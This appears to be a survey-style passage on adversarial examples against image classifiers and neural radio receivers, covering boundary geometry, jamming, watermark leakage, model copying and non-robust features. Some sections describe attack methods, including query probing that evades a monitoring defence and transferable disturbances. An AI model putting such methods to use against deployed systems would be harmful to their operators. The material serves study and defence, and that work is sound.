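Researchers can measure whether an attack becomes easier with more pixels. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) prepared three collections of images at four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. One collection shows vegetable seeds, another shows food, and the third contains AI-generated pictures that the classifier must sort by the program that made them. For each collection, they trained 64 networks, one for each combination of four designs, four kinds of training or defence, and four image sizes.

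They then used many small gradient steps to look for the smallest disturbance that would fool each network on each image. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images. The table below compares the most resistant network at the smallest size with the most resistant at the largest. It also gives the two extremes one would expect from Tanay and Griffin's dispute with Shi and Ding. Between the two sizes, n grows 39-fold and √n about sixfold.

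| Case | Fall in mean squared change | Growth in total length |
|---|---|---|
| Signal grows with the image | none | 6.2 times |
| Signal keeps a fixed strength | 39-fold | none |
| Vegetable seeds | 15-fold | 1.6 times |
| Food | 5.6-fold | 2.6 times |
| AI-generated pictures | 22-fold | 1.3 times |

All three collections fall between the extremes. The disturbance gets longer as the image grows, as Tanay and Griffin's argument implies, but much more slowly than √n, so the change per pixel shrinks. These results may differ from those for Tanay and Griffin's digits because the larger images were made differently. Tanay and Griffin enlarged small images, which adds no information, whereas Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large ones, so their larger images contain fine detail that the smaller ones lack and that a classifier can learn to use.

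One weakness of the comparison is that the design of the most resistant network sometimes differed between sizes. For the food images, the most resistant network at every size was a standard convolutional network trained on adversarial examples, and the trend still appeared.

Several theorems state that in high dimensions every classifier must have adversarial examples, provided that the images of each class are spread fairly evenly over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested this condition. They estimated the volume that each class occupies by enclosing its images in a box, and expressed it as e^(−λn). For the vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. Real classes therefore occupy a tiny fraction of the space, and the fraction shrinks as images grow. With values like these, one of the theorems guarantees only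 that the probability of an adversarial example exceeds some negative number, which is true of any probability.

They conclude that high-dimensional geometry alone may not be enough to explain the vulnerability, and leave open how much comes from the data and how much from the design of the networks. The effect of size was strongest for the AI-generated pictures, and they suggest this is because that task depends on weaker cues.

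### Predicting the nearest error from random noise

Adding artificial noise to an image avoids the problem that natural variation is not white, because the experimenter chooses the noise. If the boundary is flat, the error rate in that noise determines how far away the nearest error is.

Suppose a detector classifies an image correctly, and the image lies at a distance D from a flat boundary. White Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves the image towards or away from the boundary by a normally distributed amount, also with standard deviation σ. It carries the image across with probability p = Φ(−D/σ). Solving for the distance gives

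D = −σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) considers noise with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away. In three dimensions the noise has a typical length of 0.17, so the nearest error is further away than a typical noisy copy. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the typical length is 5.5, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error.

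Lowering the error rate moves the boundary very little. At one error in a million noisy copies, the distance is only 0.48. A detector can therefore pass a very long test with random noise and still fail on some disturbance at most a tenth as long as the noise.

The formula also explains why one defence failed. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with random changes of ±ε in every pixel, the same size as their attack. The network still misclassified 86% of the attacked digits, compared with 89% for an ordinary network. Adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples instead of random noise, reduced this to 18%. With ε = 0.25 and 784 pixels, the noise and the attack both have a length of 7. But if a detector with a flat boundary errs on 1% of such noisy digits, its nearest error is only 0.58 away, so resisting the noise gives little protection against the attack.

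Real boundaries are not exactly flat, but the argument also holds for boundaries that curve only slightly. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, clearly distinguished resistance to random noise from resistance to aimed disturbances, using linear and quadratic classifiers as examples. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, then proved that for any classifier whose boundary curves little enough, a random disturbance must be about √n times as long as the shortest aimed one.

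Their theorem also covers an attacker who can only combine m randomly chosen directions. The part of the weight vector that this attacker can reach has a length of about √(m/n), so the shortest successful disturbance is about √(n/m) times as long as it would be without the restriction. With 1% of the directions, the attacker needs about ten times the minimum length. For a CIFAR-10 image, 1% is about 31 directions, while a single random direction would require about 55 times the minimum length.

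The theorem's condition on curvature is strict. For a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 15,000 times the distance to the boundary, because a random disturbance travels about √n times that distance before it crosses, and even a slight bend matters over such a long path. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Fawzi and colleagues' estimates were very accurate for the state-of-the-art networks they measured. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, and it again predicted the behaviour of deep networks well.

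Ford and colleagues tested the distance formula on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used repeated gradient steps to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the line that the formula predicts. The aimed errors are therefore about as close as the networks' error rates in random noise would suggest, and explaining them doesn't require strange pockets in the boundary.

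The prediction can still be wrong for an individual image. With σ = 0.08, the ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.25, and the search found one at 0.19. But a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so an estimate based on one wrong class can overlook a much closer error in another.

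One result in the same study holds for a boundary of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a classifier errs on a share p of noisy copies, with p below one half, at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of an error. A flat boundary gives the largest median distance possible at a given error rate, and the five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were close to this limit. The bound applies to noisy images, so a clean image may be further from its nearest error.

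Protecting noisy images from aimed disturbances therefore requires reducing errors under random noise, which is hard. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15. It classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of new images with the same level of noise.

### Where the flat boundary fails

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the straight path from an image to its adversarial counterpart crosses many of the network's linear regions, and more of them than a path in a random direction does. This refutes the linear explanation in its literal form, which requires both images to lie in the same region. The approximate version behind the distance formula can still hold, because the weights may change only slightly at each crossing.

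Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, which maps the boundary in many directions around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the shortest disturbance that changed the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The search may miss the true minimum, so the distances are upper bounds. The table shows how accuracy fell with the length of the disturbance in the first and tenth directions, for an ordinarily trained network and an adversarially trained one.

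| Length | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 74% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 17% |

The boundary must bend or fold around the image, because flat boundaries could not produce this pattern. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a correctly classified image has nine possible wrong labels. If each wrong label had a single flat boundary, at most nine independent directions would lead to a wrong label, and a disturbance at right angles to all nine would never change the label, whatever its length. Yet in the ordinary network the tenth direction was almost as effective as the first at changing the label, and the search found 50 such directions for every image.

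Paiton and colleagues measured this bending and found it much stronger among the directions their search had picked out than among random ones. Those fifty directions are under 2% of the 3,072 in the image space, so random noise mostly tests the boundary where it is flatter. That may be why the flat-boundary formula works as well as it does. They also found that the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. This supports a different claim by Goodfellow and colleagues, that adversarial examples fill broad, continuous regions instead of lying in isolated pockets.

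Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and made it flatter. But Ford and colleagues found that their adversarially trained network departed furthest from the flat-boundary formula, with errors further away than predicted. Both findings can hold if the image has several flat boundaries at similar distances. If nine such boundaries share a 1% error rate equally, the nearest error is at about 3.1σ, compared with 2.3σ for a single boundary. Paiton and colleagues usually found a wider variety of wrong classes near an image after adversarial training, which fits this explanation.

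In the networks Paiton and colleagues measured, the more resistant ones had flatter boundaries. This counts against the view of Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear and would need more nonlinearity to resist attacks. The √n gain and the link between noise errors and distance remain good approximations for ordinarily trained networks, but neither implies that linearity itself causes the vulnerability. A flat boundary does no harm if it is far enough from the input, and that distance depends on which features the detector has learned to weight.

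## What a jammer gains from knowing the detector

Only an attacker who knows the detector's weights can get the √n gain. Radio engineers have long had to assume that such attackers exist, and one of their main defences is to keep the template secret.

Jammers work in two ways. The first kind, the noise jammer, transmits noise in the receiver's frequency band. This raises the noise level σ in the matched-filter formulas, so the separation d′ falls and the receiver misses more signals. The jammer needs to know little more than the band. *Ultra-CAN* (2026), a paper on drone radio links, tests three versions: a steady tone, noise across the whole band, and noise in part of it.

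A deceptive jammer imitates the signal the receiver is built to detect. It might record a radar's pulse and send it back after a delay, so that the radar shows an aircraft where there is none. The false echo gets a high score because it matches the detector's template, just as a real echo does, so the jammer needs no more power than a real echo has. But the jammer must be able to produce the template.

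### Protection from a secret code

Spread-spectrum radio makes the template hard for a jammer to produce. The sender writes each bit as +1 or −1, multiplies it by a code of, say, 1,000 values of ±1, and transmits the results, called chips, in quick succession. The receiver multiplies the incoming chips by the same code and adds the products to get a score. This is a matched filter with the code as its template, and the sender's bit contributes +1,000 or −1,000 to the score.

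Suppose a jammer transmits with the same power but doesn't know the code. Its chips agree with the code about half the time, so their contributions mostly cancel and leave a total of about √1,000, or 32. In terms of power, the sender's advantage is a factor of 1,000. Engineers call this advantage the processing gain and express it in decibels (dB), ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, which gives 30 dB. A jammer with 100 times the sender's power would cause errors in 0.08% of bits, and one with 1,000 times the power would cause errors in 16%.

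If the jammer can reproduce the code in time, the processing gain disappears. Its chips add up as the sender's do, so with slightly more power than the sender it can make the receiver read any bits it chooses. Timing matters because a copy of a random code that arrives one chip late agrees with the code only half the time.

Frequency hopping also relies on secrecy, because the sender and receiver jump between frequencies in an order that the jammer doesn't know. *Ultra-CAN* puts the gain from hopping, compared with staying on a fixed frequency that the jammer has found, at about −10 log₁₀ f dB, where f is the fraction of the transmission that the jammer hits. A jammer that hits a tenth of the transmission is therefore at a 10 dB disadvantage. The gain was the same for four receiver designs and would also apply to a classical correlator, because it depends only on f.

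### When the jammer can imitate any valid transmission

Information theorists model the general problem as an arbitrarily varying channel. The sender chooses an input x, the jammer chooses an input s, and the receiver sees an output y with probability W(y|x,s). The channel's capacity is the highest rate at which the sender can transmit information with as few errors as desired, whatever the jammer does.

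A jammer who knows the code can pick a valid transmission x̂ and try to make it look as if the sender had sent it. Seitz and Nötzel (2025), in *Detecting Symmetrizability in Physical Systems*, give the condition under which this works perfectly. The channel is symmetrizable if the jammer has a random strategy U(s|x̂) such that, for all x, x̂ and y,

Σₛ W(y|x,s) U(s|x̂) = Σₛ W(y|x̂,s) U(s|x)

The left side is the probability of the output y when the sender transmits x and the jammer imitates x̂. The right side is the same probability with x and x̂ swapped. If the two are always equal, the receiver can't tell which transmission is genuine, and a fixed code has zero capacity. *The Arbitrarily Varying Channel with Colored Gaussian Noise* (2019) calls the jammer's false codeword an impostor.

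Suppose the sender and the jammer each transmit +1 or −1, and the receiver gets the sum. The code has two valid transmissions, A = (+1, +1, −1, −1) and B = (+1, −1, +1, −1). If the sender transmits A and the jammer transmits B, the receiver gets (2, 0, 0, −2). It would get the same sum if the sender had transmitted B and the jammer A, so it can't tell which one the sender transmitted. Making the code longer doesn't help, since the jammer can always choose another valid transmission.

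Now suppose the sender and receiver share a secret list of random signs. The sender multiplies each value by the next sign on the list, and the receiver undoes this. The jammer no longer knows what a valid transmission looks like, so its values match the sender's only by chance. The receiver gets 2 or −2 in about half the positions and can recover the sender's value exactly. It gets 0 in the other half, which reveals nothing about the value, but an error-correcting code can fill these gaps. The capacity rises from zero to half a bit per transmitted value, even though the jammer's power is unchanged.

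This all-or-nothing pattern holds whenever the jammer's inputs are unlimited. According to *Reliable Communication under the Influence of a State-Constrained Jammer* (2017), the capacity with a fixed code is then either zero or equal to the capacity with shared randomness. *Arbitrarily Small Amounts of Correlation for Arbitrarily Varying Quantum Channels* (2013), which treats the quantum version, notes that an amount of secret shared randomness polynomial in the number of channel uses is enough, although no fixed amount is.

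A limit on the jammer's power can also prevent imitation. Suppose the sender has power E, the jammer has power P, and there is no other noise. Seitz and Nötzel cite the known capacity for fixed codes, which is ½ log₂(1 + E/P) bits per transmitted value when P is less than E, and zero otherwise. The capacity falls towards half a bit as P approaches E, then drops to zero when P reaches E, because the jammer then has enough power to send a full-strength copy of any valid transmission.

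Too much power, however, can expose a jammer. Seitz and Nötzel also simulated an optical link on which the jammer could send only the same six signals as the sender. Apart from the trivial case in which none of the sender's light reached the receiver, the jammer could imitate the sender perfectly only when both contributed the same energy to the received signal.

The theorems concern communication channels, and applying them to classifiers takes an extra step. If an attacker can move inputs of two different classes to the same point, no classifier can label that point correctly in both cases, even if its weights are secret. Adversarial examples differ because people still see the original class. The evidence for the right answer is still in the input, so these attacks can't work by perfect imitation.

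### Aimed disturbances against learned radio systems

Neural networks now perform some functions of radio receivers, so aimed disturbances can be compared directly with ordinary jamming. Sadeghi and Larsson (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, attacked a system in which one network turns each of 16 messages into a signal and a second network recovers the message from the noisy result. Each four-bit message takes seven uses of the channel. A classical system that sends data at the same rate, a Hamming code with an optimal decoder, has roughly the same error rate when there is no attack.

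The attacker doesn't know which message is coming, so Sadeghi and Larsson computed a single disturbance meant to work against all of them. It did more damage than Gaussian noise of the same power, and even at low power it raised the share of wrongly decoded messages by orders of magnitude. It still did more damage than noise when they designed it on a substitute network with a different structure and shifted it randomly in time. The trend was the same in ten further models.

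The same disturbance, with a quarter of the signal's power, did about as much damage to the classical system as noise did. The classical system also made fewer errors than the learned one under both attacks. Sadeghi and Larsson conclude that classical schemes are more robust, but they designed the disturbance for a learned decoder, so the experiment doesn't show how the Hamming code would fare against an attack aimed at it.

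The code's geometry suggests that it would be vulnerable to an attacker who knew the message. Each valid transmission consists of seven values of ±1, and the closest ones differ in three places, so each lies √3, or about 1.73, from the boundary between them. In noise with σ = 0.5, the receiver confuses such a pair 0.03% of the time. Noise jamming with a quarter of the signal's power raises this to 0.7%, and a disturbance of the same power aimed at the boundary raises it to 21%. Knowing the detector therefore helps a jammer against a classical decoder too. A single disturbance used for all 16 messages would do less damage, because it can't point towards the nearest boundary for every message.

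Later studies agree that aiming helps. Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, tested decoders built from transformers on short error-correcting codes. For one decoder and code, on a fairly clean channel, disturbances of equal size had these effects:

| Disturbance | Transmissions decoded wrongly |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 50,000 |
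| Random | 1 in 9,800 |
| One fixed disturbance for all transmissions | 1 in 640 |
| Aimed at each transmission separately | 1 in 26 |

Lei and colleagues report that the disturbances had a thousandth of the signal's energy. Random noise that weak should raise this decoder's error rate by less than a tenth, judging by how the rate changes with channel quality, so the disturbances may have been stronger than stated. This doesn't affect the comparison between random and aimed disturbances. Disturbances designed for one learned decoder also worked well against another but poorly against classical decoders.

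Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*, reached the opposite conclusion about classical systems by designing separate attacks for classical and learned systems. Their learned system converts a picture directly into a radio signal and back, while the classical one compresses the picture and protects the bits with a standard error-correcting code. Degrading the picture to a set quality took about 14 times as much attack power for the learned system as for the classical one. In a second task, sending measurements of a radio channel, it took 16 times as much.

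They attribute this to training with channel noise, which forces the decoder to respond smoothly to small changes in its input. Part of the difference may also come from what they counted as failure. The classical decoder works almost perfectly until it fails and the whole picture is lost, whereas the learned system's pictures get worse gradually. The results also depend on the quality of the attack. Against one version of the classical system, an attack that exploited the code's structure needed only a third as much power as one found by a learning algorithm. So learned receivers are not always weaker than classical ones, and much depends on whether the attack was designed for the system under test.

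Aiming a disturbance well can be difficult. Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, attacked two neural receivers for 5G. Their first disturbances did hardly better than Gaussian noise, because the gradient nearly vanished as it passed back through ten rounds of error correction. A test that stopped there would have made the receivers look robust. They then targeted the stage before error correction, using disturbances designed under different channel conditions from those in the test. One receiver failed on half of all blocks at about a seventh of the power required with Gaussian noise. That gain is far below the factor of several thousand in power that the √n argument gives for a linear detector with this many inputs.

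In these 5G simulations, the disturbance reached the antennas exactly as designed, but a real jammer's signal changes on the way. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) found in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* that a low-power disturbance had almost no effect if its designer ignored the path from the attacker to the receiver. In their simulations, knowing this path exactly helped the attacker more than knowing the exact input.

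### Templates that leak through yes-or-no answers

Even a secret template can leak if outsiders can use the detector. This problem arose in digital watermarking before it arose in machine learning. A watermark is a faint pattern that a publisher adds to an image, for instance to trace illegal copies. In a simple scheme, the pattern is random and the detector correlates the image with it, so the detector is a matched filter with a secret template. But a media player or website may contain this detector and report whether an image carries the mark.

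These answers reveal the template because a flat boundary has so few adjustable numbers. An image of 128 × 128 pixels has 2^16,384 possible patterns of ±1, but a flat boundary has only about 16,384 adjustable numbers, one for each pixel. Each answer shows which side of the boundary one image is on, which rules out some of the possible boundaries. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) note in *Fraternal Twins* that the number of boundary points needed to recover a linear watermark grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. An attacker who recovers the pattern can remove it from marked images and forge it onto others. Curved boundaries take more work, but attackers can still approximate them.

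Quiring and colleagues argue that watermarking and machine learning face the same problem. In both, a rule divides a space of vectors into two classes, and an attacker looks for the smallest change that moves an input across the boundary. Removing a watermark corresponds to fooling a classifier, and estimating the watermark corresponds to copying a classifier's weights. The two fields had had little contact, and watermarking researchers had concentrated on attackers who see only a detector's output, while machine-learning researchers had concentrated on attackers who know the weights.

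To show that comparing machine learning with watermarking was useful, Quiring and colleagues applied one defence from each field to the other. The defence they took from machine learning checks whether an input is plausible. Their watermark detector gave random answers for images that differed too much from ordinary variations of the original, such as compressed or brightened copies. In tests on 50 photographs with a well-chosen limit on this difference, the watermark was still detectable after a standard attack, and the attacker's image was visibly damaged. With a looser limit, the attack succeeded again. A tighter limit risked rejecting legitimate images and gave the attacker a second boundary to exploit.

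One defence borrowed from watermarking is to monitor queries for suspicious sequences. Someone trying to locate a boundary has to query many inputs close to it, which ordinary users rarely do. This defence was tested on five decision trees, classifiers that sort inputs through a series of simple tests. Without it, a known attack copied all five trees completely. With it, the attacker got no more than 20% of any tree before the system cut off access.

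An attacker who hid the probing among random questions did better, copying the smallest tree completely and between 8% and 48% of each of the others. An attacker who had half the training data and used it to make the questions look ordinary could copy all five. The defence therefore depends on keeping both the training data and the classifier secret. The classifier must also stay on the defender's own servers, because the defender can't monitor questions put to a stolen copy.

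### Why secrecy protects a classifier less

Nearly any random radio code of length 1,000 works as well as any other, and two of them typically have a correlation of only about 0.03. If a code leaks, the sender and receiver can switch to a new one. A classifier's designer can't switch weights so freely, because the data determine which weights are accurate. In the two-class model the best weights are Σ⁻¹μ, so two people who train linear classifiers on enough data from the same source end up with nearly the same weights. More data makes the weights more accurate but also easier for an outsider to reproduce.

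Neural networks can differ more from one another, but an attack designed on one often works on another. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, studied a network that distinguishes 11 ways of encoding information in a radio wave. One fixed disturbance with a tenth of the signal's power cut the network's accuracy by half. A disturbance designed on a substitute network of a different type worked about as well, even when shifted randomly in time. Ho, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, extend this by designing one disturbance on several substitutes at once. Hiding a network's weights probably makes such attacks less precise, but unlike keeping a spreading code secret, it doesn't take away the attacker's main advantage.

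Radio also differs from most classifiers in having a cooperating sender. In the results on arbitrarily varying channels, shared randomness restores capacity because the sender uses it too, changing the transmitted signal to match the receiver's new template. A cat's appearance stays the same when a classifier picks a new key. Watermarking is closer to radio because the publisher puts the pattern into the image and can choose a different one next time.

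Randomising a classifier gives limited protection. Designers can train many classifiers on random parts of the data or random subsets of the features, or return random answers near the decision boundary. Quiring and colleagues judge that such measures obstruct simple attacks but can't rule out successful ones. If the system uses new random numbers for each query, an attacker who can repeat a query may also be able to average out the randomness.

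A two-coordinate example shows the limitation. Let the class means be (3, 3) and (−3, −3), with white noise of σ = 1. One detector uses only the first coordinate and the other only the second. Each errs on 0.13% of inputs, and a disturbance of length 3 moves a typical input to its boundary. If the system secretly picks a detector at random, an attacker with a disturbance of length 3.5 has to guess which one is in use, and fails about half the time. Randomisation helps here because an attacker who knew which detector was in use would defeat it.

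But the matched filter, which adds the two coordinates, does even better, erring on only 0.001% of inputs. An attacker who knows its weights still needs a disturbance of length 4.24 to bring a typical input to its boundary. A disturbance of that length can reach the midpoint between the classes, where both detectors in the random pair also fail. In white noise, then, a public detector that uses all the evidence is at least as hard to fool as a secret choice among linear detectors that each use part of it.

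Randomisation could help more with networks, because their boundaries are curved and training doesn't reliably find the best fixed detector. But it helps only to the extent that the networks in the random pool fail on different disturbances, and networks trained for the same task often fail on the same ones.

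## Why the most accurate detector relies on faint features

The weights Σ⁻¹μ, which are optimal in coloured noise, can give a very faint signal a large weight if its coordinate has little enough noise. This weighting makes the detector more accurate but also easier to fool.

Suppose two equally common classes differ in two features. Feature A has a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1. Feature B has means of +0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.001. Dividing each feature's mean by its variance gives optimal weights of 1 for A and 100 for B, so the score is A + 100B. A detector that uses only A misclassifies 16% of inputs, while the optimal detector misclassifies Φ(−√11), or about 0.05%.

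A typical input from the positive class has A = 1 and B = 0.1, and scores 11. Lowering B by 0.11 brings the score to zero, and lowering it any further reverses the decision. Fooling the detector that uses only A takes a shift of 1 in A, which is about nine times as large. The table shows the damage when an attacker adds the worst disturbance of length 0.2 to every input.

| Detector | Error rate without attack | Error rate under attack |
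|---|---|---|
| A only | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| A and B with optimal weights | 0.05% | 99.7% |

The optimal detector's weight vector lies 84° from the template μ. Tanay and Griffin measured almost the same tilt in a classifier that had overfitted its training digits. The detector here uses the exact means and variances, so its tilt does not come from overfitting, and more training data would only bring a learned detector closer to these weights. If people can see A but not B, they will see nothing wrong with the altered inputs.

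### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that real networks are vulnerable for this reason. In their view, networks respond to patterns that predict the label, including some that people can't see. Many earlier explanations had treated adversarial examples as flaws caused by high dimensions or overfitting.

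They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y f(x)] > 0

It is robust if the correlation stays positive when an attacker adds the worst allowed disturbance δ to each input:

E[min_δ y f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if the attack makes this average negative.

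For linear features, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, split the second quantity into two parts. Let f(x) = aᵀx/s, where s is the standard deviation of aᵀx over all the data. Under an ℓ2 limit of ε, the correlation that survives the attack is

E[y f(x)] − ε‖a‖/s

An attack reduces correlation most for features that vary little. When the attacker's limit, ε, is 0.2, the correlation of feature A falls from 0.71 to 0.57, while that of feature B falls from 0.95 to −0.95. B is the more useful feature because its correlation is higher before the attack, but it is non-robust. It would count as robust if ε were below 0.1, so whether a feature is robust depends on the attacker's limit as well as on the data.

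Goh then looked for such features in CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and frogs, using the main directions in which the images vary. No single direction was both useful and non-robust. The fine-grained patterns were non-robust, but each predicted the label only weakly. Adding many of them together produced a useful, non-robust feature.

Weak evidence can add up in this way even when no coordinate has low noise. Suppose that 400 independent coordinates each have a mean of +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses one coordinate errs on 46% of inputs, and one that adds them all errs on 2.3%. Changing every coordinate by 0.1 toward the other class moves a typical input to the decision boundary.

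Goh also found a weakness in the definition. Mixing a useful, robust feature with a fragile one that carries no information about the label can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. The definition doesn't distinguish this mixture from a feature like B, whose fragile part is itself informative.

### Two ways to measure a disturbance

Ilyas and colleagues model the two-class detection problem with Gaussian classes and use the matched filter for coloured noise as the classifier. In their model, vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance. The attacker's limit applies to the ordinary length of δ, but the classifier responds to the length of δ relative to the noise, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), known as the Mahalanobis distance. A change of 0.11 is 0.11 standard deviations in feature A but 3.5 in feature B.

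Their first theorem measures the effect of this mismatch on the loss, which is high when an input is improbable under the model of its own class. The attacker tries to raise the loss but pays a price C for the size of the disturbance. With n coordinates, the loss rises by

tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − n

where I is the identity matrix and tr adds up the diagonal entries. If the noise is uncorrelated, a coordinate with variance s contributes (Cs/(Cs − 1))² − 1. This is close to zero for a noisy coordinate and grows without limit as s falls towards 1/C. With C = 2,000, feature A contributes 0.001 and feature B contributes 3. For a given total variance, the increase is smallest when the noise is white. Dividing the total variance equally between A and B would make it about 750 times smaller.

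The formula doesn't contain μ, however. It measures how much an attack worsens the model's fit, not how many decisions it reverses. A low-noise coordinate with the same mean in both classes would raise the result as much as B does, although the classifier would give it no weight. The link between accuracy and vulnerability comes from the weights Σ⁻¹μ, as in the two-feature example.

The second theorem describes adversarial training in the same model. The training learns the correct means but replaces Σ with

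Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²)

The number 1/λ is zero without an attacker, which gives Σ_r = Σ, and it rises with the attacker's limit ε. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix makes the classifier treat every coordinate as noisier than it is. This hardly affects feature A, but it greatly reduces the weight on feature B:

| 1/λ | Weight on B relative to A | Error rate without attack | Disturbance that reverses a typical input |
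|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.05% | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 7.4 | 4.5% | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 13% | 0.75 |

These figures only illustrate the trend, because the theorem applies to small values of ε and to a slightly simplified problem. The simplification becomes exact as the number of coordinates grows. A detector designed for the worst case within a fixed limit can even ignore B altogether.

In the table, the angle between the weights and the template falls from 84° to 41°. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general result of this kind and use it to explain why the gradients of adversarially trained networks tend to look more meaningful to people.

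Results for Gaussian classes need not hold for photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that a classifier on a simple Gaussian task can reach perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs even after training on data altered by an arbitrarily strong attacker, but that this doesn't carry over to CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) is closer to practice because it analyses how a network learns from structured data. It proves that ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust feature, and that adversarial training suppresses it. The data in that proof are still idealised, so the evidence for real networks comes from experiments.

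### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the patterns that attacks manipulate are useful on their own. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose a target class and added a disturbance of length at most 0.5 that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class. They then relabelled the image as the target class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "ship". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

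In one version, the target classes were chosen at random, so the visible content of an image was almost useless for predicting its new label. In the other, every class had a fixed target, so all dogs might be labelled as ships. A network that learned to recognise visible dogs from this second set would misclassify dogs in the test as ships. The experiment was also run on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

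| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11% on the ImageNet task. The disturbances therefore contained patterns that also predict the labels of unaltered images.

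The two-feature example gives the same ranking. If an attacker shifts B by 0.2 to match a random label, only B predicts the new labels, and a detector trained on them errs on 0.08% of normal inputs. If the attacker always moves B to the opposite class, the trained detector gives A a weight of −1 and B a weight of 100. It has learned A backwards but still errs on only 0.3% of normal inputs, because B outweighs A. Real networks lost far more accuracy, so the example explains the direction of the result but not its size.

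*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* proves that, for any data distribution, an idealised wide two-layer network trained on mislabelled adversarial examples makes the same predictions as one trained on correctly labelled, unaltered inputs.

This account also suggests why an attack designed on one network often works on another, since networks trained on similar data learn similar faint features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

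### How much of the result comes from visible features

An attack that changes faint features also slightly changes visible ones. In the two-feature example, the worst disturbance is in the direction of the weights (1, 100), so a disturbance of length 0.2 moves A by 0.002 towards the target class. If the targets are random, A is otherwise uncorrelated with the new label, so even this shift creates a correlation that a network could learn. With fixed targets, A's original value of about 1 is much larger than the shift, so A still indicates the wrong class.

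*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with ten linear features that provably withstand disturbances of length 0.25. A linear classifier that used only these features reached 23.5% accuracy on normal images after training on the random-target set. Visible features can therefore explain part of the 63.3%, and a nonlinear classifier might extract more from them than this test did. After training on the fixed-target set, the same method gave 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% figure, though lower, is therefore stronger evidence that faint features are useful by themselves.

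### Adversarial examples that carry no usable feature

Ordinary attacks exploit useful features, but an attack can also succeed without them. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) designed disturbances that fool one network but leave the predictions of ten similar networks unchanged. A pattern that predicts the label should affect all eleven networks, so this requirement filters out most shared features. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed target for each class.

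| Attack | Fooled the attacked network | Fooled a newly trained network | Accuracy after training on relabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ limit | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
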